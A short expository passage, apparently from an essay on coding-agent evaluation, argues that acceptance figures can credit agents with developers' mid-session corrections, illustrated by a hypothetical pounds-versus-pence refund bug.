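Acceptance figures can also credit agents with work that people did. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which analyses 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, notes that studies of accepted code don't examine how developers correct an agent while it works. Suppose the shop's developer notices that the refund function expects pounds, tells the agent to use pence, and then submits the result. If a maintainer merges it, the records show one successful change by an agent. Without that correction, the agent might have submitted the version that refunds £2,500.
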